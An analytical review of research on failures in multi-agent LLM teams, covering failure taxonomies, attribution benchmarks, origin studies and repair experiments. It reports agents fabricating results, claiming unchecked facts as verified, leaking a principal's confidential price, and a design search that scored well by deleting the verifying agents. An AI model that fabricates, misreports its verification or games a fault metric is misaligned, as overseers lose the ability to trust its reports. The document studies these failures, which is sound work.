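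Debates are a poor test of handoffs because every agent has the question and reads what the others wrote, so little information can get lost. Only 29 of the 3,211 failed debates (under 1%) were labeled as having poor information sharing. In 494 (15%), the agents did not act on a useful correction or warning that was visible to them. A stricter handoff schema might have prevented some of the 29 failures but seems unlikely to help with the 494.

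### Agents that work for different people

Agents lose information much more easily when they can't see each other's files. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied agents that act for different principals, the people or organisations whose instructions they carry out. For example, a buyer's agent may negotiate with a seller's agent, or a law firm's agent may need a document that only another agent holds. Each agent in the study ran in a separate container with its own files, passwords and tools, and could reach the others only by message.

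The study covers more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, 224 of them legal tasks. It used the newest models of the three studies: Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, two versions of GPT-5.6, and Grok 4.6. The researchers derived 20 failure modes in four categories from the traces, and they call the set A²-Failures.

| Category | What goes wrong | A case from the traces |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery and delegation (5 modes) | An agent doesn't find out what another can do, or fails to pass on work or results | A coordinator received the legal conditions for a discount but never sent them to the agent in charge of the customer's record |
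| Grounding and consistency (5 modes) | An agent has a wrong picture of what others hold, or two parties file records that conflict | A legal agent reported that nobody had provided an expert's report, which was with a colleague it had not contacted |
| Verification (4 modes) | An agent relies on an unchecked claim, or notices a contradiction and does nothing | A shopping agent saw that a merchant's story about low stock conflicted with the shipping board, and gave up the purchase anyway |
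| Conduct and fidelity (6 modes) | An agent acts against its principal's interests or breaks the rules of the exchange | A seller's agent revealed its secret minimum price while confirming a lease |

The delegation failures include scope distortion, which MAST lacks. It occurs when an agent passes on a task but drops, narrows or broadens a constraint that came with it, such as a price ceiling, a cap on renewals or the need for approval. This happened to the librarian's closed days, which disappeared in the delegated instruction, so the label places the fault there. Scope distortion is the label most relevant to lost requirements, but Shekkizhar and colleagues do not say how often it occurred.

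#### When agents contact each other

In the legal tasks, assignments varied in how openly they said that a colleague had the missing documents. The lead agent could always look up its colleagues in a directory. The best predictor of whether it contacted them was whether the assignment named the documents they held. If it didn't, many leads wrote the memo from what they already had. One Claude lead contacted none of its four colleagues because, it said, they had "no role in this deliverable". In 46 runs where a lead running on Codex sent no messages, it never mentioned the other agents.

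This makes it harder to count specification errors and handoff errors separately. The visible fault is a missing handoff, but a sentence in the assignment would often have prompted the agent to make the handoff. Annotators could disagree about whether to blame the agent for not asking or the assignment for not telling it whom to ask. There were exceptions, such as a Codex lead that noticed its assignment mentioned eight documents but its folder held four, and wrote to a colleague to ask about the rest.

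Agents were also sometimes wrong about what they could do. In a task about a recent football final, the only agent with web access tried its built-in browsing tool, which was blocked, and told the other agents that it couldn't search. It never tried to fetch a page from the command line, which is how a different agent in the same position found the result. The average score in these tasks was 1.00 when the agent with web access ran on Codex and 0.67 when it ran on Cursor.

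#### The missing re-check

Shekkizhar and colleagues found no trace in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source without being told to. In one run, a coordinator that could search the web submitted an answer stating that four outlets agreed, though it had read only other agents' reports of them.

The agents did make other kinds of check. Two negotiators compared the terms of their contract line by line, and one of them redid the arithmetic. In a software release where the procedure required a test, the releasing agent ran it, rejected the first version and approved a later one. But the agents didn't independently look up facts that colleagues had given them.

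A count of zero is more surprising the more opportunities there were. By a common rule of thumb, if something never happens in n independent trials, its true rate is probably below 3/n. With 2,500 opportunities the limit would be about 0.1%, and with 100 it would be 3%. Many claims in these scenarios concerned private files that the other agent couldn't open, so there must have been fewer real opportunities than runs. The researchers also relied on automated tagging, checking only the most consequential tags by hand, and they acknowledge that the tagging may have missed some failures. The result is still strong evidence that spontaneous re-checking is rare, at least with these models and instructions.

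#### What the appendices add

The rest of the paper gives few rates, and the researchers say their claims concern which failures occur. They report that as teams grew, leads more often filed their work before a colleague they had contacted replied, since a larger team leaves more requests open. In the contract negotiations, 73 of 175 valid agreements (42%) had matching paperwork but missed value that both sides could have shared.

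That second figure suggests that these failures differ from those in the other studies in that they often occur in runs that count as successes. A lead agent that contacted neither of its two colleagues still scored 0.87 on a legal review, because the score depended on the finished document. In a dispute over a service outage, the two sides agreed on a $24,000 credit and passed all ten checks, although the vendor's agent had disclosed confidential findings. A study that labelled only failed runs would leave that disclosure out.

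### Why the percentages cannot be pooled

The studies count different things in different runs, so averaging them would not give a better estimate of why agent teams fail.

| Source | Runs labelled | What the percentages mean | What the labels miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley dataset | Successful and failed runs of seven systems | Shares of labels | An unclear or incomplete specification |
| Sebin and colleagues | 310 runs of a single agent | Mostly shares of runs | Real handoffs, and evidence the agent never looked for |
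| Pitre and colleagues | Failed debates of two or more rounds, plus 500 successes | Shares of debates | Work passed on through files, tools or delegated tasks |
| Shekkizhar and colleagues | More than 2,500 runs across separate principals | Few overall rates | General model errors unrelated to the separation |

Incorrect verification accounts for 9.1% of the Berkeley labels but appears in 66% to 94% of failed ITBench runs. Much of this apparent tenfold difference arises because the first figure counts labels and the second counts runs. At about three labels per run, as in the April data, 9.1% of labels would correspond to 27% of runs. The rest of the difference could come from the models, the tasks, or the inclusion of successful runs in the Berkeley figure.

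The three Berkeley categories are almost equally common when measured by the share of runs they affect. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) found system design issues in 58.1% of the full set of 1,642 traces, inter-agent misalignment in 53.3% and verification failures in 55.2%. System design leads clearly by share of labels because a run with one such fault tends to have others from the same category. About a quarter of the traces had no failure label.

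Labels can also have opposite meanings, so changing the unit wouldn't be enough. In MAST, an agent that withholds information from a colleague has failed. When the other agent represents a competitor, the principal may want its agent to withhold information, and the failure may be telling the other agent too much. Adding the two counts would produce a total for "information problems" that no single change could reduce.

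A missing label doesn't show that a fault is absent, either. Shekkizhar and colleagues argue that step repetition, lost history and conversation resets, which make up about a fifth of the Berkeley labels, do not arise when each agent keeps its own context. Yet the ITBench agent had only its own context and repeated steps in most of its runs. It is more likely that Shekkizhar and colleagues didn't label these faults because they were looking for failures caused by separation and left general model errors aside.

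Some researchers have stopped looking for a universal list of failure modes. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) generates a new set from each system's traces, under three fixed headings for faults of the system, of particular roles and of the subject area. It assumes that no true taxonomy exists. This approach should give developers more useful labels but make comparisons between systems even harder.

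Failure proportions can be difficult to compare even when studies share a taxonomy and a way of counting, because the share of inter-agent failures depends partly on how much a system makes its agents communicate. For example, an agent can only ignore advice that it receives. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), on agents that can consult a stronger model, assigned one main MAST failure mode to each failed run in every version of its system. On SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, verification failures were common in every version, and many failures also came from ignoring advice when something other than the agent decided when it should consult. On τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, agents ignored advice far less often.

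## Does the label on a failure name its cause?

A failure label shows that a fault occurred in a run, but not that it caused the failure. If a fault often causes failures, it should at least turn up more often in runs that fail than in runs that succeed. Cemri and colleagues made this comparison for ChatDev and MetaGPT, without telling the labelling model which runs had succeeded. The main rows are:

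| Failure mode | ChatDev, successful | ChatDev, failed | MetaGPT, successful | MetaGPT, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Disobey task specification | 20.0% | 25.0% | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| 1.3 Step repetition | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 22.2% |
| 1.5 Unaware of termination conditions | 0% | 10.0% | 0% | 11.1% |
| 2.2 Fail to ask for clarification | 10.0% | 5.0% | 8.3% | 5.6% |
| 2.4 Information withholding | 0% | 5.0% | 0% | 5.6% |
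| 2.6 Reasoning-action mismatch | 10.0% | 15.0% | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| 3.2 No or incomplete verification | 10.0% | 10.0% | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| 3.3 Incorrect verification | 20.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% | 27.8% |

Disobeying the task specification is a poor sign of failure here. It is slightly more common in ChatDev's failed runs than in its successful ones, but in MetaGPT it is twice as common in the successful runs. A run can still succeed if the agent breaks a requirement that the final check doesn't test, or corrects the mistake later. Nine in ten successful debates also contained an error.

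The percentages seem to come from very few runs. They fit 10 successes and 20 failures for ChatDev, and 12 successes and 18 failures for MetaGPT, which matches the 30 hand-checked runs of each system. If so, ChatDev disobeyed the specification in 2 successful runs and 5 failed ones, and one more case among the successes would have made disobedience more common in successes than in failures. MetaGPT disobeyed it in 4 successful runs and 3 failed ones. Across both systems, the label appears in 6 of 22 successes (27%) and 8 of 38 failures (21%). Researchers would need roughly 1,100 runs of each outcome to reliably detect a difference between 20% and 25%, so these data can't show that disobedience is harmless, but they give no reason to assume that it caused the failure wherever the label appears.

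Cemri and colleagues regard two other faults, not knowing when to stop and withholding information, as much more dangerous. The first appears in only four runs and the second in two, and all six runs failed. If the faults were unrelated to the outcome, all four runs with the first fault would still fail by chance about 15% of the time, and both runs with the second about 40% of the time. Even a larger sample would not by itself show that the faults cause failure, because a hard task can make agents both break rules and fail.

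### What the experts blamed

Zhang and colleagues tried to get closer to causes with their dataset, Who&When. Human experts named one responsible agent and one decisive step in each of 184 failed runs, instead of marking every fault they saw. The tasks were questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, which usually require web searches and several steps of reasoning. The dataset covers 127 systems. One of them, Magentic-One, was built by hand and produced 58 of the runs. The other 126 were small teams that a program called CaptainAgent assembled automatically, and each produced one run on a single question.

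The labelling took three experts about 84 hours in total, or nearly half an hour per log. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels and discussed those until everyone agreed. A decisive step is defined as one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, but the experts identified it by reading the logs, and nobody corrected the step and ran the team again. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) note in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that the labels rest on expert judgement.

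Zhang and colleagues then tested whether language models could reproduce the labels. Models named the agent best when they read the whole log at once, with an average accuracy of 53.5%, compared with about 21% for random guessing. They named the step best when they read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, but average accuracy was only 14.2%, compared with about 12% for random guessing. Accuracy fell as the logs grew longer, and in the longest Magentic-One runs the models almost never found the right step.

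All three methods that Zhang and colleagues tried made mistakes on individual runs, but each correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible for failures. A developer who only wants to know which agent fails most might therefore get a useful answer from fairly unreliable labels.

### Automatic attribution in 2026

By late 2026, the best methods identified the right agent in about 70% of the Who&When runs and the exact step in about half. Liao and colleagues first reconstruct which steps used information from which earlier ones. They then trace the wrong answer backwards, pick up to four possible causes, and ask a model whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) selects the steps that connect to the final answer through a handoff or through a repeated number, name or phrase. It gives a model these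 steps in detail and a short overview of the rest. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a filter that removes irrelevant parts of the log before another method processes it.

| Source | Runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best 2025 averages | Both kinds, equally weighted | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Liao and colleagues | Magentic-One | 74.1% | 32.8% |
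| Liao and colleagues | Generated teams | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Luo and colleagues, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | All 184 | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Luo and colleagues, with GLM-5.3-Flash | All 184 | 66.3% | 46.7% |
| *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* | Apparently all 184 | 72.3% | 50.0% |

The last row has the highest overall pair of percentages, and both match whole numbers out of 184. The rows can't be strictly ranked, because Luo and colleagues gave the model the correct answer to each question and Liao and colleagues did not. *BLADE* (2026) reports a higher step accuracy, 57.6%, but that figure is an average over five sets of runs that include artificial errors.

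Part of the improvement comes from better models. When Luo and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 only the whole log and the correct answer, it named the right agent in 66% of runs and the right step in 28%. Under the same conditions in 2025, GPT-4o scored about 55% and 10%. But long runs remain difficult. On LongRCA, a set of 1,140 failures that average 156 steps, Luo and colleagues found the exact step in at most 24% of runs. They haven't tested whether correcting the steps they identify would make the runs succeed.

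Scores are much higher for errors that researchers planted themselves. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier that located 90.9% of the planted errors in the Who&When Pro benchmark, but 27.1% of the errors in natural failures from another benchmark, TraceElephant.

Planted errors can leave clues that have nothing to do with the mistake. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) reports that a game-playing agent in Who&When Pro stopped writing out its reasoning at the planted error in 310 of 311 runs, so a rule that picked the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. Models trained on these labels scored almost 100%, then lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error. The audit didn't include the original Who&When, whose failures occurred naturally.

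Who&When has a different problem, which is that some of its labels name an agent at fault in runs that ended in a crash. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, searched all 184 logs for a crash message and found it in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs (45%). In those runs, the model provider's content filter had rejected a request from the orchestrator, which ended the agents' work. In 25 of them, the experiment's script then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The human labelers blamed the orchestrator in 4 of the 25 and another agent, usually the web-browsing one, in 21.

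Many of those labels may still be right, since the web-browsing agent could have gone wrong long before the crash. When Wang and colleagues studied a sample of these runs in detail, they usually found an earlier fault. But we can't tell from the log whether the team would have recovered if the filter had let it continue. A developer who saw only the labels would also never learn about the filter.

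### Where 95 failures began

Wang and colleagues then looked for the origin fault of each run. In their example, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. An annotator who labelled the visible behaviour would probably mark the waiting, but the origin fault was the decision to rename an account instead of searching the staff directory.

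For the main study, the researchers wrote a four-page protocol and had Claude apply it to 95 failed runs, 88 from Who&When and 7 from the Berkeley collection. A separate instance of Claude read each log in full and had to cite a specific step or line for each event it recorded. The researchers kept the Who&When labels out of this process so they could compare them with the results afterwards.

| Origin | What went wrong | Runs | Share |
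|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision | An agent had adequate information but chose badly | 40 | 42% |
| Fabrication | An agent asserted a fact or result it had never observed | 25 | 26% |
| Misread evidence | An agent misread or dropped information it had received | 10 | 11% |
| Coordination | A handoff between agents went wrong | 8 | 8% |
| Interface | A tool or the connection to it was at fault | 7 | 7% |
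| Specification | The brief was defective, and the agent could not have known | 4 | 4% |
| Environment | An external system was at fault | 1 | 1% |

Some of the fabrications are very basic mistakes. One agent gave a tool placeholder text instead of a real access key, and the tool reported success. In Who&When, failures typically originated 18% of the way through the run and became visible after about another two-thirds of the run.

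Specification and coordination together account for 12 of the 95 runs, or 13%, with a margin of error from about 7% to 21% because there are so few runs. The combined figure is more reliable than its two parts because the two categories are hard to tell apart. In ten runs, the manager of a CaptainAgent team gave its group a garbled version of the question or a different question, so the agents worked on the wrong task. Only eight runs in the study are labeled as coordination faults, so at least two of these ten must have another label, probably specification.

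The definition of a specification fault is also strict, because it excludes a vague brief if the agent could have recognised the problem. Benchmark questions with a single correct answer are probably defective less often than ordinary requests at work, so the figure may be higher than 4% in other settings.

The ranking also depends on the mix of systems. CaptainAgent teams supplied 59 of the 95 runs. Of their failures, 39% began with a fabrication, compared with 7% for Magentic-One. None of the 29 Magentic-One failures began when the system received the task, but 20% of the CaptainAgent failures did.

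#### How far to trust the origins

These shares rest on the judgement of a single language model, Claude, which rated its confidence as high for only 38 records. Wang and colleagues have no figure for agreement between human annotators, and they expect a human check might move some runs from one kind of origin to another.

The runs are also old, and newer models could change the shares, as with the Berkeley labels. The generated teams used a 2024 version of GPT-4o. The tasks were questions and small programming jobs in sandboxes, and in 92 runs no agent changed anything in a system that other people use.

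The comparison with the human labels in Who&When is the closest thing to an outside check. The step Claude named as the failure's origin matched the experts' decisive step in 40 of 88 runs (45%). Claude chose an earlier step in 37 runs, usually because a plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption and the experts had picked the step that acted on it. In the 11 runs where Claude chose a later step, the experts had mostly picked a real error that the agents later repaired.

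That 45% is close to the step accuracy of the best attribution methods. Some answers marked wrong on Who&When may therefore reflect a different view of where an error begins, so a score of 50% does not prove that the method misdiagnosed the other half of the runs.

### One symptom with five origins

Claude also gave each run MAST labels, 2.9 on average, so each run's labels can be compared with the origin of its failure. It labelled 44 runs "incorrect verification". In all 44, a check had reached the wrong verdict, but the errors these checks let through had five kinds of origin.

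| Origin of the error | Runs | What the verifier needed to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision | 16 | The facts on which the decision depended |
| Fabrication | 16 | The source of the claimed fact |
| Coordination | 6 | The user's original question |
| Misread evidence | 4 | The page or tool result itself |
| Specification | 2 | The brief, for gaps or contradictions |

The tester's failure in the library example belongs in the coordination row because the planner left the rule about closed days out of its note. A more capable tester with the same note would probably have passed the program too. If an agent had invented the daily fine, the tester would have needed the library's price list instead.

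Only 9 of the 95 failures began at the stage where agents check their work or decide whether it is finished, although 44 runs were labeled as having incorrect verification and 44 as having missing or incomplete verification.

The label "disobeying the task specification" shows the same gap between label and origin. It appeared in 49 runs, or 52% of all runs, and made up about 18% of all labels. Of those 49 runs, 23 began with a wrong decision, 15 with a fabrication and 5 with a coordination fault. At most 4 can have begun with a defective specification, because the whole study contains only 4 such runs. The label accurately describes the final answer, which did violate the request, but gives little indication of why the violation happened.

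Predicting the label from the origin is no easier. Planning faults were among the three most common origins for every label that appeared in at least five runs. One bad plan can lead an agent to repeat steps, act against its own reasoning and skip a check.

### Evidence that the agents didn't use

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), evidence contradicting the error appeared in the log before the failure became visible. In 32 of these, it appeared before the error itself. The agents acted on the evidence in only 7 runs. In 41 runs an agent received it and never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One verifier, for instance, noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

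In most of these failures, the team already had information that could have exposed the error. The count doesn't measure how often agents ignore contradictory evidence in general, because every run in the sample failed. If an agent notices a contradiction and corrects its error, the run may well succeed and never enter the study. Contradictions are also easier to spot in a log when the reader already knows that the run failed.

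An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%), and the team responded in 34 runs, usually with a new plan or another attempt. None of the responses fully removed the error. This is partly to be expected in a sample of failures, but the new plan also typically changed the next action without correcting the mistaken belief behind the old plan. Magentic-One's orchestrator would detect that the team was stuck in a loop and order a change, but the same loop would return in a different form.

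### What a task contract or a judge could have reached

Wang and colleagues also had Claude assess which controls could have reached each error. A control qualified if it could have detected the error and acted on the part of the system the error affected. For example, restoring an earlier saved state would have been enough in 35 runs, but checkpoints were counted as reaching the error in only one, presumably because a saved copy can't detect errors. Claude could list several controls for each run and marked one as the most direct.

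| Control | Most direct | Could have reached |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads evidence the agents didn't use | 11 runs | 70 runs (74%) |
| Task contract fixed at the start | 17 | 64 (67%) |
| Check of beliefs against the environment before acting | 17 | 41 (43%) |
| Rule that stops loops and stalled runs | 14 | 38 (40%) |
| Record of the source of each stored fact | 20 | 36 (38%) |
| Tests | 8 | 20 (21%) |
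| Coordination protocol | 4 | 18 (19%) |

A task contract is a specification that the team can't alter as its plans change. It states the required outcome, what lies outside the task, what evidence the answer needs, and what the agents may do. Claude judged that such a contract could have addressed 67% of the failures, although only 13% began with a specification or coordination fault.

Both figures can be right, because a control can catch errors it did not cause. Suppose an agent has to find a museum's opening hours and invents them. The error originates in the fabrication, since nothing was wrong with the request. But if the contract requires a source for the hours, the team has a clear reason to reject the answer. An independent judge could catch the same error by comparing the answer with the pages the agent visited. The judge's 74% is close to the 72% of runs that contained contradicting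 evidence, as expected of a control that relies on such evidence.

The two controls also overlap. Their counts, 64 and 70, add up to 134, but there are only 95 runs, so at least 39 runs must be within reach of both. The column for the most direct control avoids this double counting and gives much lower figures, 18% for the contract and 12% for the judge.

Wang and colleagues say they did not run the teams again with the controls in place, so none of these percentages is the share of failures that the controls would remove. To prevent a failure, a real judge would have to notice the evidence, reject the answer and explain the problem, and the agents would then have to fix it. If the judge noticed the error in 60% of the 70 runs and the agents repaired half of those, it would save 21 runs, or 22% of the failures. Those rates are invented, but the agents' poor record of responding to warnings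 is a reason not to assume much better ones. The sample also contains no successful runs, so it can't show how many correct answers the judge would have rejected.

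## How much failure did better prompts and a changed team structure remove?

Unlike Wang and colleagues, Cemri and colleagues tested repairs by running the changed teams. For each of two teams, ChatDev and MathChat, they made one version with rewritten prompts and another with reorganised agents, then measured success with the same language models as before. The better version of each team removed roughly a fifth to a third of the failures. However, the ChatDev result depends on very few tasks. Every change also altered both the instructions and the checking, so we can't tell which of the two helped.

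### The changes to ChatDev

ChatDev's simulated company includes a chief executive, a product officer and a technology officer. In the traces, the product officer sometimes ended a discussion with the chief executive before the two had covered all the task's constraints. A constraint they skip may never reach the programmer, just as the librarian's rule about closed days never reached the coder.

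For the first repair, Cemri and colleagues changed only the role prompts. The new prompts allowed only the senior agent in a conversation to end it. They also told the reviewing agents to look for task-specific edge cases, which might include illegal moves in a chess program.

The second repair let work return for another round of review, whereas the original design only moved it forward through the phases. The run now ended only when the technology officer confirmed that the team had dealt with every review comment. A limit on the number of rounds prevented endless loops.

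The researchers tested both versions on two sets of tasks. ProgramDev-v0 has 32 requests for small programs, from a body-mass calculator to a two-player chess game. OpenAI's HumanEval has 164 short Python functions to write.

### The changes to MathChat

In the original MathChat, a student agent works with an assistant that can run Python. Cemri and colleagues tested it on 200 problems from GSM-Plus, a set of school maths questions altered to trip up models. They ran each version of MathChat six times with GPT-4 and six times with GPT-4o.

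The better prompt kept the same two agents but organized their instructions more clearly and added a section on verifying the answer. The new team structure had three agents: a problem solver that reasoned without tools, a coder that wrote and ran Python, and a verifier that reviewed their discussion. The verifier could accept the answer or ask for more debate, and only it could end the conversation.

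### Success rates and removed shares

| Team and tasks | Original success | Better prompts | New structure | Removed by prompts | Removed by structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, ProgramDev-v0 | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% | 12.5% | 20.8% |
| ChatDev, HumanEval | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% | 7% | 18% |
| MathChat, GPT-4 | 84.75% | 89.75% | 85.50% | 33% | 5% |
| MathChat, GPT-4o | 84.25% | 89.00% | 88.83% | 30% | 29% |

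ChatDev's gain of 15.6 percentage points on ProgramDev-v0 is the largest in the table, but it still failed on 59% of its programs after the more successful repair. The better MathChat prompt added only five points but removed a larger share of failures, because MathChat had far fewer failures to begin with.

The ChatDev percentages match 8, 11 and 13 successes out of 32, so the new prompts gained three programs and the new structure gained five. Some of that could easily be luck. In the most favourable case, each repair kept all eight original successes and only added new ones. If chance alone were changing the outcomes, five changes would all go in the same direction about 6% of the time, and three changes would do so 25% of the time. The HumanEval gains are about one and three functions out of 164. The repairs probably helped ChatDev a little, but the 12.5% and 20.8% reductions in failure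 are very rough estimates.

The MathChat results are more reliable because the runs were repeated. With GPT-4, the better prompt clearly beat the original, but the version with a separate verifier gained only 0.75 points (p = 0.4). With GPT-4o, both versions improved on the original (p = 0.03). If the researchers' Wilcoxon test compared the runs in pairs, 0.03 is the lowest p-value it can produce from six pairs, so each new version must have beaten the original in all six. However, the repeated runs only account for the randomness of the models, and another 200 problems might give a different gain.

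Cemri and colleagues don't present either repair as a general solution. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly treats the changes as plausible fixes within benchmark frameworks, not as methods that developers can apply to any system.

### Specification or verification?

The main text of the Berkeley paper credits ChatDev's 15.6-point gain to an added verification step. The appendix describes the change as a move to a cyclic structure, with repeated reviews and a technology officer who decides when to stop. The two descriptions are compatible, but a developer who read only the main text might add one check at the end, which is not what the researchers tested.

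The other changes were mixed in the same way:

| Change | Instructions and roles | Checking | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, better prompts | Senior agents decide when a conversation ends | Reviewers look for edge cases | Conversations may last longer |
| ChatDev, new structure | The technology officer decides when the work is finished | Reviews repeat until the officer is satisfied | The team gets more attempts |
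| MathChat, better prompt | Clearer layout | New section on verifying the answer | The same agent solves and checks |
| MathChat, new structure | Three specialised roles | Separate verifier | The problem solver has no tools |

Researchers therefore can't use the prompt repairs to measure the effect of a better specification alone, or the structural repairs to measure the effect of a verifier alone. To separate the two effects, they would need four versions of each team: the original, one with clearer instructions, one with more checking, and one with both. They would need the version with both because the two changes may fix the same failed runs.

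ChatDev's review loop also gives the team more chances to get the program right, so some of the gain could come from extra attempts rather than from the technology officer's approval. A fair comparison would give the original team the same amount of extra computation, perhaps by letting it start again when its own tests fail.

The MathChat results are limited evidence that the gain did not require an extra agent. With GPT-4o, a single agent instructed to check its own work did as well as a team with a separate verifier, and with GPT-4 it did much better. The verifier may still have been useful with GPT-4, because splitting the work between a solver without tools and a coder may have caused new errors that offset the ones it caught.

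### MetaGPT's documents

MetaGPT, whose agents pass each other standard documents, had 60% to 68% fewer design and inter-agent faults than ChatDev, but 1.56 times as many verification faults. The drop in design and inter-agent faults looks like strong support for structured handoffs.

The two teams differed much less in actual failures. ChatDev failed in 20 of its 30 hand-checked runs and MetaGPT in 18 of its 30. MetaGPT had about two-thirds fewer faults in two of the three categories but only 10% fewer failures, and a gap of two runs could be chance.

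One explanation is that MetaGPT's weaker checking let through errors that ChatDev's reviewers would have caught. Another is that many of ChatDev's extra faults did no harm. Its agents talk more, so they have more chances to repeat a step or ignore a remark, even in runs where the program works.

The two systems also differ in their roles, order of work and amount of review. A controlled test of the documents would keep ChatDev's agents, phases and checks and change only the form in which each phase passes on its results. Cemri and colleagues did not run that test.

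### Where the 53% comes from

Sebin and colleagues give a larger figure in their later article on the outage agent. They write that prompt engineering for memory failures brings improvements of only about 15.6%, while adding a summariser agent, or a state machine that enforces termination, can bring up to 53%. A state machine is a fixed set of stages with rules for moving between them, so a program rather than an agent decides when the run is over.

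The 53% figure comes from a tutorial that Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) posted in November. They built a simple team of agents with LangChain, a toolkit for language-model applications, and used an automatic MAST annotator to find its faults. They then replaced a redundant agent with one the team lacked and gave the agents a memory of earlier steps. With the same model, performance rose by 53% "compared to the initial design".

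That wording points to a relative gain, and a relative gain doesn't determine the removed share. If s0 is the original success rate and g the relative gain, then

removed share = g × s0 / (1 − s0)

A 53% relative gain raises a success rate of 20% to 30.6%, which removes 13% of failures. The same gain removes 35% of failures if the starting rate is 40%, and almost 80% if it is 60%. The tutorial's summary gives the relative gain without the success rates, so the changes could have removed a small share of failures or most of them.

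Sebin and colleagues are also wrong to contrast the 53% with 15.6%, which they present as the limit of prompt engineering. The 15.6% is ChatDev's gain in percentage points from the new structure, while better prompts gained 9.4 points. The ChatDev experiment was also not mainly about memory. In relative terms, ChatDev's success rate rose by about 38% with better prompts and 62% with the new structure. If the 53% is relative, it is lower than the gain from the new structure.

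Their article also attributes the 53% to either a summariser or enforced termination, although the tutorial changed the team's members and memory at the same time. The developers of an outage agent have even less reason to expect the same gain, because Sebin and colleagues did not test these changes on that agent.

### When a program redesigns the team

In December 2025, the Berkeley group used a program to redesign a team. In *Automating Algorithm Discovery*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues started with a coder, a tester and a reviewer modelled on MetaGPT. OpenEvolve, which repeatedly edits code and keeps the edits that score well, then changed the team's prompts, roles and message routes. The score was 1/(1 + number of MAST faults), so fewer faults meant a higher score.

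The original team had 38 faults over six programming tasks. After 46 rounds of search, the revised team averaged about one per task, or roughly 84% fewer faults. The most useful single edit, according to the group, narrowed the prompts. The coder's original prompt said only that it was an expert Python programmer, and the new one added that it should write code and not plan, review or explain. The search also changed the team so that each message went to a named recipient, and it added a verifier.

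This is a large drop in labels, but the score doesn't measure how many programs worked. The new verifier checks that the code and tests are valid Python, and that the tests include a test function or an assertion and mention a function from the code. It doesn't run the tests, so the librarian's program, which charges fines for Sundays, would pass.

In another search, the group also let OpenEvolve change the number of agents. It removed the tester and the reviewer and left two coders. Verification faults disappeared because no agent was doing verification, and the score rose to about the same level as in the earlier search, but the programs got worse. A developer who judged the new team by its fault labels would have chosen a team that failed more often.

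In a second post under the same title, Kadakia, Cemri and colleagues also measured correct answers. They began with three agents that solved Olympiad maths problems and ran two searches for a better design on 20 problems. One search rewarded only correct answers, and its redesign solved 25% of 100 new problems. The other also rewarded a low number of MAST faults, and its redesign solved 33%.

The second team therefore had 11% fewer failures than the first. This difference measures the value of adding fault labels to the search, not the share of the original team's failures that the redesign removed. The 11% figure is also uncertain, because a gap of eight problems in 100 could be chance and the gain is given as six points elsewhere in the post.

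The winning team had seven agents. One rewrote the problem as a single standard line that had to keep all the numbers and conditions, and another solved the problem again from that line alone. The second solution could catch an arithmetic mistake, but if the rewritten line left out a condition, the second solution would omit that condition too.

### Tests with newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the ChatDev and MathChat repairs with current models. The closest studies from 2026 take failed runs, correct something partway through, and let the agents continue. Their results are a reason for caution about any repair tested only on failed runs.

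*MASIF* (2026) includes MathChat on GSM-Plus among its setups. The researchers restored failed runs to the point of a suspected fault and continued them once with the original step and once with a correction written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the original step, 42.1% of the failed MathChat runs succeeded. The correction did not clearly improve on this, although corrections helped in some other setups.

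Cemri and colleagues judged the better MathChat prompt by average success over all 200 problems, so lucky successes and unlucky failures should roughly cancel out. But a study that reruns only failed problems has no successes to lose, so even an unchanged team will seem to improve. If MathChat solved 40% of its failed problems with a new prompt, that alone would be very weak evidence that the prompt helped.

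Chance rescues were much rarer on long web tasks. *Repair or Resample?* tracked 536 failures of teams built with AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One, all running deepseek-v4-flash.

| Treatment of a failed run | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Start again, with no guidance | 3 | 6.90% |
| Start again after reflecting on the failed answer | 3 | 4.29% |
| Start again with advice from a critic agent | 3 | 3.73% |
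| Resume from a random step, with no evidence of a fault | 1 | 3.73% |
| Resume from a suspicious step, with a specific instruction | 1 | 20.15% |

Advice from a critic was no better than a plain restart, probably because the critic saw only the failed answer. The last method watched each step for four symptoms: a broken constraint, repetition, an unresolved error, and an action that didn't fit the plan. When it found one, it returned to that step and told the agent what to fix. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of choosing the right step from the benefit of giving a useful instruction.

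One of the restarts also succeeded without the data the task required. A CrewAI team had to find how often it snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago over ten years, but it couldn't get the weather records from the web pages. On a restart it still had no records, and it answered 30% based on what it described as general historical patterns. The answer was correct, so the checker counted the run as repaired.

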